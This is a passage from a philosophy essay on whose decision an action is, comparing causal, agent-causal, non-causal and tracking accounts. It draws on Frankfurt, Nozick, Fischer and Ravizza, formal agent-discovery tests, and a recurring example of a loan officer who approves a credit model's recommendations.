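As a defence of the theory of action, this seems right, since the man did raise his voice and nobody else did. But it is less help for deciding whether ending the friendship was *his decision*, because a person can do something intentionally that he never settled on doing. The answer may depend on whether he took part fully or badly, which a list of the desires and beliefs that caused the act doesn't capture.

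### Attitudes that speak for a person

Frankfurt gave his own answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, a 1971 paper that Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Besides wanting things, people want to have, or not to have, some of their desires. Frankfurt calls these second-order desires. His example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave a drug so that he knows what the craving feels like, but doesn't want the craving to lead him to take the drug. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

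Frankfurt then compares two addicts. The first hates his addiction and fights it, but the craving always wins. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he has a second-order volition that sides with the desire to abstain. He thereby identifies with that desire and makes it more truly his own, so he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires wins. He may reason cleverly about where to buy the drug, but he identifies with neither desire.

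Watson objects that second-order desires are only more desires. If a person can fail to identify with her craving, she can also fail to identify with her wish to be free of it, and the same is true of any third-order desire. Frankfurt thought that a decisive commitment could end the series, because someone who has made up her mind has no further question to ask. That may be true, but then the desire gets its authority from the commitment, and the higher-order desires explain little. Watson also mentions citizens like those of *Brave New World*, who might be content with the desires that others have bred into them. This kind of manipulation is a problem for several accounts, not only Frankfurt's.

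Velleman's own candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person cannot step back from this desire as she can from a craving, because in asking whether to go along with it she is already looking for reasons. When her other motives conflict, it can reinforce the one she finds best supported, much as we imagine the person herself stepping in to decide. But "acting in accordance with reasons" can mean two things. Nobody can give up acting for some reason or other and remain an agent, yet a desire to do that cannot settle the choice between two courses if there is a reason for each. A desire to act for the *best* reasons could settle it, but people often lose that desire and go on acting.

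Michael Bratman bases his account on plans, arguing that a person's intentions organise her life over weeks and years and are not mere by-products of her desires. Some of these intentions are what he calls self-governing policies, about how much weight to give her various desires when she deliberates. A recovering drinker, for example, may have a policy of never counting his thirst as a reason for choosing one restaurant over another. According to Bratman, this policy has the authority to represent the drinker's own standpoint because it ties his present choices to his past and future ones and so helps to make him one person over time. He can revise the policy, but it keeps that authority until he does.

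Bratman can reply to Watson that a policy's authority comes from what it does, not from its place in a hierarchy. He has more trouble with people who surprise themselves. Someone who has refused beggars on principle for thirty years may, against her policy, empty her wallet for a stranger. Many of us would still call the gift her own decision, and perhaps the first real one she had made about giving to beggars. Bratman could say that she was revising her policy as she opened her wallet, but this is harder to maintain if she goes back to refusing beggars the next day, as she may.

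*Agency and Alienation* argues that we should stop looking for an agent amid the workings of the mind, as these proposals all do, and should instead recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits. This avoids the question of which attitude represents her standpoint, but an employer or a court that wants to know whether a signature expressed somebody's decision must still ask about that person's attitudes.

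### The person herself as the cause

If no state of a person can play her role in causing a decision, perhaps she causes it herself. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that people have a power to produce effects and that we probably get our idea of a cause from exercising it. Roderick Chisholm revived the position in a 1964 lecture, *Human Freedom and the Self*, which is also in Watson's collection.

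Chisholm argues by elimination. Suppose one man shoots another. If the shooter is responsible, he had the power both to fire and not to fire. But if his beliefs and desires caused the shot, he could not have held back. If nothing caused the shot, nobody is responsible for it. So the shot must have a cause other than an earlier event, and the only candidate left is the man himself. Chisholm calls causation by an event transeunt and causation by an agent immanent. In an example from Aristotle, a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. Chisholm places the man's contribution a little earlier, at some event in the brain. He calls each of us, when we act, "a prime mover unmoved", because we cause such an event and nothing causes us to cause it.

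The first step of this argument relies on the principle that a responsible person could have done otherwise, which Frankfurt disputed in 1969. The second step relies on the claim that someone whose desires cause her act had no alternative, which compatibilists deny. So the argument will convince only those who already think that freedom and determinism conflict.

Another doubt about immanent causation is how a brain event that the man causes differs from one that simply happens, if he does nothing to bring it about. Chisholm answers that the man caused one and not the other, and that this is no more mysterious than the difference between one event following another and one event causing another. But we can test whether one event causes another by intervening on the first, whereas we can't change whether the man exercised his power while leaving his beliefs, desires and brain as they were.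 Removing him would remove all of these too. C. D. Broad raised a further difficulty about timing. The woman at the window existed all morning, so the bare fact that *she* caused her decision can't explain why it came at five past eight.

Timothy O'Connor's version, in *Persons and Causes* (2000), gives reasons a larger role. The agent directly causes her intention, and her reasons make her more inclined to cause one intention than another but don't determine which one she will cause. The timing is then less mysterious, because her reasons and circumstances change during the morning. But giving reasons this role makes another objection more pressing.

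It is Strawson's worry about luck, which Peter van Inwagen turned into a thought experiment in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Applied to the woman at the window, it goes like this. Suppose that God rolls the world back to one minute before her decision and lets it run again, a thousand times over. Each run starts with the same woman, the same thoughts about the wet coat and the same powers. If nothing settles her decision in advance, she will not always decide the same way. Say that she takes the bus in about 700 runs and cycles in about 300. Then

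P(bus | everything up to one minute before) ≈ 0.7,

and nothing about her explains why today's run was one of the 700. It looks as if she took the bus by chance. It does not seem to help to say that she caused each decision herself, because whether she would cause the one or the other was also a matter of chance.

Defenders of agent causation reply that her decision isn't a matter of luck, because luck is what happens to a person without her control. In each of the thousand runs, she exercises control by causing one decision when she could have caused the other. She also has reasons either way, since her dislike of wet coats explains taking the bus and her wish for exercise explains cycling. We may not be able to explain why she took the bus *rather than* cycling, but she can control which she does without such an explanation.

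The reply is consistent, and the thousand runs don't refute it, since a free power to go either way would produce just such a mixture. But it works only for someone who already accepts that an agent's causing something is in itself control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one standing complaint about the theory is that it cannot explain what the agent's exercise of control consists in. Answering the luck objection would in effect require that explanation. The theory is also hard to apply, because an observer who sees the woman's reasons, her deliberation and her boarding the bus has no further sign of whether she caused the decision as an agent or her reasons alone caused it.

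### Reasons without causes

Other philosophers think that both sides went wrong by looking for a cause. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe explained intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people in the house. Each answer to "Why?" describes the same action more broadly and shows what he is trying to do. The question does not apply to the pump's clicking if he says he did not know he was making the noise. He knows what he is intentionally doing without having to watch himself. Anscombe explains his action without citing an event in his mind that caused his arm to move.

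Such a view has to explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Charles's poisoner wants both to spare Charles pain and to be rid of him, and pouring the poison serves both purposes. Someone who follows Anscombe might ask whether he would put the bottle down if a doctor came in with a drug that stopped the pain. If he would, mercy was his reason. This is a natural way to tell which reason he acted on, but it assumes that what he does depends on whether one of his reasons still holds, and Davidson would take that dependence as evidence of a cause. The non-causal theorist has to insist that acting for a reason consists in this pattern, and that no cause need lie behind it.

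Carl Ginet addressed Davidson's challenge more directly in *On Action* (1990). On his account, a person acts in order to reach a goal if, while acting, she intends *by that very act* to reach it. The poisoner acted out of mercy if, as he poured, he intended by this pouring to spare Charles pain. If he also wanted to be rid of Charles but did not intend to achieve that by pouring, he did not act on that desire, however strong it was. The intention's content determines which reason he acted on, and the intention does not have to cause the act.

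Ginet's account does distinguish a reason acted on from one that was merely there, so Davidson was too quick to say that only causation promises to do this. But the account may draw the line in the wrong place. Suppose the poisoner has both intentions, and the one about mercy makes no difference to anything he does. On Ginet's account he acts for both reasons, though many people would say that he only told himself he was acting out of mercy.

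A further question is what makes the pouring his act at all. Suppose he holds the bottle over the glass with the merciful intention, and a muscle spasm tips his hand. The intention is about the movement and accompanies it, but he has not poured anything. Ginet would say that a volition is missing, an uncaused act of will that makes the movement an action. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views of this type, a volition must cause the movement in the right way. So Ginet does without causation only between the reasons and the will. He still needs it between the will and the body, along with some answer to deviant causal chains. He must also accept that volitions are uncaused, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that they are events in the brain.

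A milder criticism of Davidson concerns what reasons are. When the loan officer approves an application because the applicant has a steady income, her reason seems to be the income, not a state of her own mind. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation of what she does. A causal theorist can agree that the income is the reason and add that it leads her to approve the application only because she believes the applicant has it. This correction is useful when we ask what the loan officer was considering when she signed.

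### Signing without thinking

A loan officer has reached her sixtieth file of the day, and the model recommends approval. She glances at the screen, signs and reaches for the next file while thinking about dinner.

On Davidson's view the signing was intentional, because she wanted to get through the queue and believed that signing would move it along. It was intentional although none of this crossed her mind. Davidson held that a cook who adds spice to a stew acts intentionally as long as he would have reasoned that it improves the taste, had he been aware of his attitudes. But her wish to clear the queue gave her no reason to lend to this applicant, and it would have led her to sign a refusal just as readily. Her attitudes explain why she signed the file, and the recommendation explains why she signed an approval rather than a refusal. If she never meant to settle whether the applicant should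 have the loan, Mele's condition fails, and she did not decide that question. It does not follow that the model decided it, because on Davidson's account the model would need beliefs and desires of its own.

Anscombe's question leads to a similar division. If asked why she was signing, the officer can answer at once. If asked why she lent this man twenty thousand pounds, she may have to look at the screen to find out that she did. In that case she knew she was signing, but she approved the loan unintentionally, much as the man at the pump made his clicking noise. If she did know she was approving the loan, and can only say "the model recommended it", she approved it intentionally and for that reason. For Ginet, this depends on what she intended by the signature at the time, which may have been only to finish the file.

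By Frankfurt's test, whether she guided the approval depends on what she would have done if something had been wrong. Suppose the recommendation had been to lend two million pounds to a student with no income. If she would have stopped, she was like the driver coasting downhill, and the approval was under her guidance even though she did not intervene. If she would have signed that too, she guided only the pen. Her guidance may also cover some mistakes and not others, since an absurd sum is easier to notice than a slightly overstated salary.

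Chisholm would ask whether she had the power to refuse. She did, so he could count the approval as hers even on her worst afternoon. But she may have had this power without using it. If habit and the sight of the recommendation were enough to cause the signature, then events caused it and she did not cause it as an agent. No record the bank could keep would show which of these had happened.

For Frankfurt's later critics, especially Bratman, the answer depends on what happened before four o'clock. Suppose she spent her first months in the job checking the model's recommendations against her own reading of the files, found that they rarely differed, and adopted a policy of following the model unless something looked odd. Then her approval carries out a policy that reflects her own judgment, and her lack of thought is no more troubling than a driver's when he changes gear. But perhaps the habit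 formed gradually as the queue grew longer, and she has never considered whether it is a good way to lend money. In that case she resembles Frankfurt's wanton in this one respect, and the approval she signed doesn't reflect any view of her own.

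## Tracking accounts: a decision belongs to whoever's reasons it follows

On a tracking account, facts about how a loan officer would respond to different files determine whose decision an approval was. The bank can test this by slipping a file with a forged payslip into her pile and seeing whether she still signs, though it cannot find out which of her mental states caused her to sign.

### Nozick on knowing and acting

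Robert Nozick developed the idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) to distinguish knowledge from lucky belief. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it is right has a true belief about the time, but she would have believed the same thing an hour later. On Nozick's account, which Barrington sets out in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, a person S knows that p when four conditions hold:

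1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. Had p been false, S would not have believed it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

To check the third condition, we imagine the situations in which p is false that are most like the actual one. The actual situation meets the fourth condition, since p is true and S believes it. The fourth condition also covers nearby situations in which p is still true but small things are different, so it excludes beliefs that a trivial change would have removed.

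Nozick noticed a problem with the third condition. A grandmother sees her grandson running around outside and believes that he is well. If he had been ill, he would have stayed at home, and the family would have told her he was fine to spare her the worry. She would still have believed he was well, but she can see that he is, so surely she knows it. Nozick's solution is to keep the method the same and ask what she would believe if the boy were ill and she *still used her eyes* to find out. She would see that he was ill, so her belief tracks the truth.

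The family's lie is a backup cause, like the second assassin who would have shot the dictator. Barrington points out that Nozick's two conditionals closely match Lewis's conditions for causal dependence, so they face the same problem cases. Lewis can trace the steps between cause and effect, but Nozick has only his clause about the method, and it is unclear what counts as the same method. If the grandmother's method is looking at the boy, he might have sat reading when ill, and she would have thought he liked the book. If it is watching him play outside, he might have pottered in the sandpit, and she would have thought he was tired. We could define the method as watching him dash about, but then he dashes about in every situation we compare, even when he is ill, so watching him can't reveal his illness.

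The same difficulty arises with decisions. Suppose the loan officer reads a file and approves the loan because the applicant has a steady income. If the file had been more complicated, she would have given up and copied the model's recommendation. Whether her approval tracks her reasons may depend on whether we count reading and copying as two methods or as one method, "dealing with a file".

Nozick extended tracking from belief to action by replacing truth with rightness. According to *Meeting 7* (2019), a handout from a Harvard course on his book, the obvious translation fails because "right" can mean either permitted or required. Suppose a woman gives money to one of two equally good charities. If "right" means permitted, the fourth condition implies that she would give to this charity whenever she may, but she might just as well have chosen the other. If "right" means required, the third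 condition implies that she would not give to it unless she had to, which is no part of being a good person. Nozick therefore used a different sense in each condition:

- If the act were not permitted, she would not do it.
- If the act were required, she would do it.

He also saw the need for a clause about her motive, which would have the same role as method does for belief. Someone may do his duty after careful thought, but if the act had been wrong, something else would have led him to do it without any thought of its morality. In the handout's reconstruction, we should ask what he would have done if he had considered the act from the same motive.

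This kind of tracking is compatible with determinism. Van Inwagen kept the facts fixed in his thousand replays, whereas Nozick changes them and asks whether the woman at the window would then choose differently. Even if earlier events made it certain that she would take the bus on a wet morning, it can still be true that she would have cycled on a dry one. For moral choices, we imagine changes only in the ordinary facts that make an act right or wrong, not in morality itself.

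Nozick was not satisfied with tracking value as an account of free will. He called it "a nice description of something else", which we might be happy to have. The handout agrees, since it is hard to see why only right acts would be free. It suggests that he had instead described what makes a person deserve credit for doing right. That seems correct, because a clerk who carefully embezzles from his employer has made a decision that does not track rightness at all.

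To identify a decider with Nozick's conditions, we have to replace rightness with the reasons of a particular party, good or bad. A decision then follows the clerk's reasons if he would not have embezzled when they ruled it out, and would have embezzled when they required it. The conditions don't cover choices between options that his reasons merely permit, such as which account to raid first. Earlier in the same chapter, Nozick proposed that people sometimes assign weights to their reasons in the act of deciding, instead of discovering weights that were already there. On that view, which might fill the gap, the choice of account is the clerk's because he gave one consideration more weight. Nozick gave up the proposal because he was not convinced that such assignments would be more than arbitrary.

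The conditions can also be met without any influence. When you see lightning nearby, you know that thunder is coming, although the thunder doesn't cause your belief. Barrington argues that Nozick can count this as knowledge only by reasoning backwards: if no thunder had been coming, there would have been no lightning, so you wouldn't have expected any thunder. Lewis banned such reasoning from his theory of causation, and it would cause problems here too. Suppose that Ann and Ben learned lending from the same instructor and weigh every file alike. By the same reasoning, if Ann's reasons had been different, the instructor would have taught something else, so Ben's decisions would also have been different. Ben's decisions would then follow Ann's reasons, even if the two had never met.

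To avoid this result, we have to intervene on Ann's reasons without changing the teaching. But that makes the tracking test a test of causal influence. Unlike Davidson's account, it allows the influence to take any route, including through other people who do as Ann wants.

### Fischer and Ravizza on guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of this family in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person is responsible for an act only if she has "guidance control" over it, which requires that the process that actually leads to the act is responsive to reasons and is her own. They call this process a mechanism, though it can be ordinary deliberation. To test whether it is responsive to reasons, we keep the mechanism the same, vary the reasons and see what it leads her to do. They focus on the actual mechanism because of a kind of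 case that Frankfurt introduced in 1969, in which a standby device would have forced the same act but never had to.

Responsiveness has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three strengths:

- **Strong:** if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise it and do otherwise because of it.
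- **Weak:** there is at least one possible situation in which she has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.
- **Moderate:** she would recognise a range of reasons that form an understandable pattern, and there is at least one possible situation in which she would act on a sufficient reason.

Suppose the loan officer reads a baker's file and approves his loan. The table compares four ways she might have dealt with good reasons to refuse him.

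| If there were good reason to refuse | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would see it and refuse, whatever it was | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She would see it, but refuse only if the payslip was forged | No | Yes | Yes |
| She would refuse over debts of exactly £40,000, but see nothing wrong with £50,000 or a forged payslip | No | No | Yes |
| She would sign anyway | No | No | No |

Strong responsiveness is too strict a condition for control. An officer who knows that the baker cannot repay, but signs because he is a friend, has failed to act on a sufficient reason. If control required strong responsiveness, that failure would excuse her, even though it is what we blame her for. Weak responsiveness requires too little, because an officer could meet it by objecting to £40,000 of debt but not to £50,000, a pattern nobody could make sense of. Fischer and Ravizza therefore choose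 moderate responsiveness, which *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) describes as regular receptivity combined with weak reactivity.

It may seem odd to require that someone recognise many reasons but act on as few as one. Fischer and Ravizza defend this by arguing that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Mele replied with the example of a man so afraid of going out that he would leave his house only if it caught fire. The man could see many good reasons to go out and would act on one of them, so he meets the requirement. But it hardly follows that he could go out to post a letter. The officer who refuses only forged payslips might be in a similar position, though in her case laziness seems a likelier explanation than incapacity.

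Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, ownership, concerns the person's history. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which most people do gradually as they grow up. She has to see her choices as affecting the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and base both beliefs on appropriate evidence. The man whose courage the hypnotist implants an hour before a fire has never taken responsibility for a process that works in this way, so on their account his rescue of the child does not come from a mechanism of his own. A less welcome result is that if one of Strawson's students stopped believing that anyone deserves blame, she might no longer own the mechanisms behind her decisions.

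An officer who follows the model as a matter of policy is a harder case. If the relevant mechanism is the model and the officer together, it may well respond to debts and income, and she may have taken responsibility for it when she adopted the policy. The approval could then be hers even though she recognises nothing about this baker. If the mechanism is only what happens in her head, it responds to little besides the recommendation. Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for telling mechanisms apart, and rely on our intuitions about when two are the same. This is a serious gap in applying their account to people who work with machines, although others have since made tracking a condition on automated systems.

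### Whether following reasons is only a sign of responding to them

Frank shoots his enemy out of revenge. He would have held back if he had learned that the man had five children who depended on him. Another man, whom Carolina Sartorio calls Insensitive Frank, shoots his own enemy out of the same desire, but would have done so even if he had learned of five such children. Suppose neither victim had dependent children. On an account like Fischer and Ravizza's, only Frank acted with the control that responsibility requires. But the two men had the same motives and did the same thing, so it is unclear why a difference that never showed in anything that happened should matter to who was in control.

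Sartorio answers that the two acts had different causes, because the absence of dependent children was among the causes of Frank's act but not of Insensitive Frank's. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) objects that this lets in far too many causes. If the absence of good films caused someone to stay at home, so did the absence of burglars chasing her out of the house. In *Free Will, Causation, and Absence*, Clarke (2018) also challenges Sartorio's proposal. For its own solution, the 2022 paper borrows Lewis's idea that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. The fact that Frank would have held back for the sake of dependent children is information about how his act came about, so it can help explain the act.

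*Actual Control* (Heering, 2020) rejects the tracking approach altogether. It contrasts two views of what it is to respond to a reason. Modalists hold that the reason and the act must go together across a range of possible situations. Explanationists, including Heering, hold that the reason must explain the act in the right way, whatever would have happened otherwise. Suppose two friends meet at a foreign railway station. If each has a separate explanation for being there, their meeting is a coincidence. If they arranged to meet, one explanation covers both of them being there. Heering thinks that responding to a reason is like the arranged meeting, because a single explanation that does not split into separate parts covers both the reason and the act.

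Heering's later paper *Explanationism about Freedom and Orthonomy* supports the view with an everyday example. A man leaves his partner and says he did it because a villain had threatened to kill him. His partner can reject this excuse if the threat was real but wasn't why he left. Heering concludes that only what explains an act can make it free or unfree, so a threat that would have produced the same act but played no part in it is irrelevant.

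He also argues that people have what he calls rational blind spots, local internal obstacles that would keep them from responding in the neighbouring situations. Suppose the officer approves the baker's loan because his income is steady. If his income had been falling, the file would have reminded her of her father's bankruptcy, and she would have approved the loan out of pity. Her approval does not depend on the income, but the income is still her reason. A follower of Fischer and Ravizza can say that pity would be a different mechanism. This reply works only if we can tell mechanisms apart without first asking which of them responds to reasons.

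For a single past decision, Heering seems to be right. A pity the officer never felt would be a strange reason to deny that she based her decision on the baker's income. But "explains in the right way" has the same gap as Davidson's "causes in the right way", and the notion of a unified explanation only partly fills it. Cases in which people freely act against good reasons show this. In one of Heering's examples, a man driving to a job interview passes an injured person whom he knows he should help. No good reason explains why he drives on. Heering responds that the man exercised his capacity to respond to reasons, but badly. To distinguish him from someone without that capacity, we would presumably have to consider what he does, or would do, on other occasions.

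Explanations are also hard to observe. The officer's own account of why she approved the loan may be wrong, as the experiments on choice blindness suggest. If the officer's decision changes when we vary the baker's income, we have better evidence of her reasons. Following a person's reasons across different cases may be only a sign of responding to them, but it is often the best sign available.

For one purpose, predicting who will make future decisions, tracking is more than a sign of who decides. If the bank wants to know whether the officer will decide next month's loans, an explanation of last month's approval is not enough. Her reasons may change when interest rates do, and the bank needs to know whether her approvals would change with them.

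### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned a similar idea into a formal test. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for what to do in each circumstance. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

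Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, then

P(cheese) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Heading left gives it only a 0.30 chance. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will head left. It should also head left if q stays at 0.9 and the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25.

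The experimenter can then find out what the mouse is after. If she gives it cheese wherever it ends up, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The test thus identifies both the decision and the goal by experiment, without assuming either in advance. Kenton and colleagues prove that it gives correct answers under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents always choose what is best for their goals. A person on her sixtieth file of the day will not always choose that way.

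Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on when the room is cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a program that has learned from rewards usually stops adapting once its training ends, so Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as the agent, and generally not the finished program. By the same reasoning, a credit model that the bank trained last year and never updates is not an agent, although the bank's practice of training and retraining models may be.

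The definition gives a less obvious result for actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning. One component, the actor, chooses an action A, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action would bring. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward R. The actor's goal is to maximise the critic's estimate for the action it takes, Y = Q(A). The critic's goal is to make that estimate accurate, so it maximises W = −(R − Y)².

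Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right a reward of 3. An accurate critic estimates 1 and 3, and the actor goes right. If we swap the rewards but freeze the critic, the actor still goes right, because the estimate for going right is still 3. The reward is now 1, and W falls from 0 to −4. If we let the critic learn again, it will estimate 3 for left and 1 for right, and the actor will go left. The actor adapts to changes in the estimates and the critic adapts to changes in the world, so by the definition they are two agents with different goals, neither of which is the reward. Yet the pair ends up wherever the reward is highest, and Kenton and colleagues note that one can also describe it, in less detail, as a single agent that maximises R.

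They gave no argument for that description, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They prove that the single-agent description is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, which roughly means that the two give matching predictions under matching interventions. Anything can be said to maximise a quantity that never varies, so to avoid finding agents everywhere, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

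Their test extends to larger groups. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes determined how much each country polluted. They then changed the citizens' preferences and checked how well they could predict the results by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. When each country took the median vote, this cut the prediction error by 88.6% compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% larger than under that assumption. The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple preferences, but it suggests how "the bank decided" could be more than a figure of speech, depending on whether the bank's procedures make its loans respond to changes as a single lender's would.

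*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) questions how objective such findings are. It argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on the observer's choices, such as where the system ends or what counts as a goal. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could count as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. The paper cites Kenton and colleagues' admission that the results of the test depend on which variables the investigator includes. If she leaves out a real decision, the test will label whatever that decision directly affects as a decision instead. Suppose the bank's risk department sets the score at which the model recommends approval, and the officer always signs accordingly. An investigator who leaves out the department's choice could find that the officer makes the decisions.

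Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. The actor and critic are two agents in one description and one agent in another, and both descriptions are accurate. But some descriptions predict badly, as the example of the random-citizen countries shows, and an investigator has good reason to avoid those. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible basis for choosing. In the risk department example, the remedy is to include the department.

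*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition but requires an agent to be able to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, not just to adapt. A reader commenting on the online summary of the work, also titled *Discovering Agents*, points out that people can change their policy because of a single event. The mouse learns only between trials, which keeps its policy separate from each choice it makes, but one shocking case of fraud could change how the loan officer reads the very file in front of her.

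Kenton and colleagues themselves raise the most telling difficulty for using their test to identify who decided. A woman and a robot work towards the same goal, and the robot has to infer her preferences from her behaviour. Their test assigns all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as a mistake that occurs because the case breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope a later version will separate the two. One of their suggestions is to consider what each can remember when it chooses. But a test based only on which goal a decision follows cannot separate them, because the robot's choices follow the woman's goal just as her own do.

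## Cases in which the cause and the reasons followed belong to different parties

The robot's choices follow the woman's reasons, although she does not make the choices. Conversely, someone can help produce a decision that would have been the same whatever her reasons were. The table gives a version of the loan officer's case for each combination. The officer helps produce an approval if something she thought or did about this application was among its causes. The approval follows her reasons if the loan would have been refused had those reasons counted against it.

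| | The approval follows her reasons | The approval does not follow her reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **She helps produce it** | She reads the file, sees a steady income and approves. If the income had been unsteady, she would have refused. | No loan can go out without her signature, but she signs whatever the model recommends. |
| **She does not help produce it** | While she is on leave, a program that applies her current lending priorities approves the loan. If she changed her priorities, it would approve different loans. | Head office approves the loan on criteria she rejects, and the letter to the customer carries her printed signature. |

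Clearly, the officer who reads the file made the decision and the one whose printed name head office used did not. The officer on leave is harder to classify. She has some causal influence, since changing her priorities would change what the program approves. But she has never heard of this applicant, so she has settled his case only in the general way that a legislator settles cases that later fall under her law.

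No loans would go out without the signature of the officer who signs everything, so her signature is a cause of each one. But changing her opinion of an applicant would not change which loans go out, because she never consults it. An auditor who tested only whether loans depend on her signature would wrongly attribute every lending decision to her. Most causal theorists would avoid this mistake, because her wish to keep the queue moving is no reason to lend to anyone. Her case is therefore a problem for the view that every cause of a decision is a decider, but not for causal accounts as such. To separate causal accounts from tracking accounts, we need cases in which one person makes up his mind in the normal way while the outcome depends on what somebody else wants.

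### An intervener who never has to act

Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes such a case to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it. Everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to appeal to this principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out.

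Frankfurt begins with a man called Jones, who has decided for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only out of fear, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, even if the threat would have made him do the same thing without it.

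A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man named Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to decide and intervenes only if he sees that Jones will decide the other way. He might know this because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. Black could intervene with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain, whichever the reader thinks would leave Jones no alternative. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Nozick had used a similar example in lectures some years earlier.

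If we remove Black from the story, Jones does the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt argues that a fact cannot excuse someone if it does not help explain why he acted, so Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black. In place of the old principle, Frankfurt proposes that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. He includes "only" because someone may act partly because he has no alternative and still be doing what he really wants to do.

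*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the common objection that Jones still has a "flicker" of an alternative because his face could have twitched. The usual reply is that a twitch comes before a decision and is not something Jones decides, so it is too slight to make him responsible. Alvarez makes a deeper objection in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, arguing that nothing could cause a person to perform an *action* he cannot avoid, given what it is to act. If she is right, Black could at most have moved Jones's body. John Martin Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can accept what Frankfurt says about Jones, because the case does not show that responsibility is consistent with determinism.

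These disputes are about responsibility and alternatives. Jones made the decision whichever side is right, and this is awkward for a simple tracking account. If Jones's reasons had favoured the other option, Black would have stepped in, and Jones would have done the same thing. If Black had wanted the other option, he would have made sure that Jones took it. So what Jones does would change with Black's reasons but not with Jones's own. Black only watched, but the decision belongs to him if we apply the tracking test to the whole arrangement.

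Fischer and Ravizza avoid this result by considering only the mechanism that actually operated. That mechanism was Jones's own deliberation, which would have led him to the other option if his reasons had favoured it and nobody had interfered. But identifying the mechanism requires knowing what caused the decision, so their account relies on a causal condition to give the right answer.

Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a programmed machine could take Black's place. Suppose that a bank's software would overturn any refusal of a loan to the chairman's nephew. The loan officer reads the nephew's file, finds it sound and approves the loan, so the software does nothing and she made that decision. But whoever set up the software decides whether the nephew gets loans in general, because no judgement of hers could stop him getting one.

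### Reasons that someone else put there

Black never intervenes on Jones, but Derk Pereboom has designed cases in which the interveners do act, through the person's own reasoning. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* gives the fullest version. Just before Professor Plum starts thinking about whether to kill White for selfish reasons, a team of neuroscientists presses a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. If they had not pressed it, he would have let her live.

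Pereboom designs the case so that Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. Plum wants to act on the desire that moves him, he is often selfish anyway, and the desire is not irresistible. His deliberation also responds to reasons. Pereboom supposes that it takes 15 "egoistic strength units" to ensure the murder, and that the team induces exactly 15. If Plum had just received a large pay rise, ensuring the murder would have taken 16, and he would have spared White.

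In Pereboom's second case, neuroscientists create Plum and program him from the start to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing at home and in his community has the same effect. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In all four cases, he kills White for selfish reasons, and factors beyond his control ensure that he will.

1. Plum is not responsible when the team presses the button.
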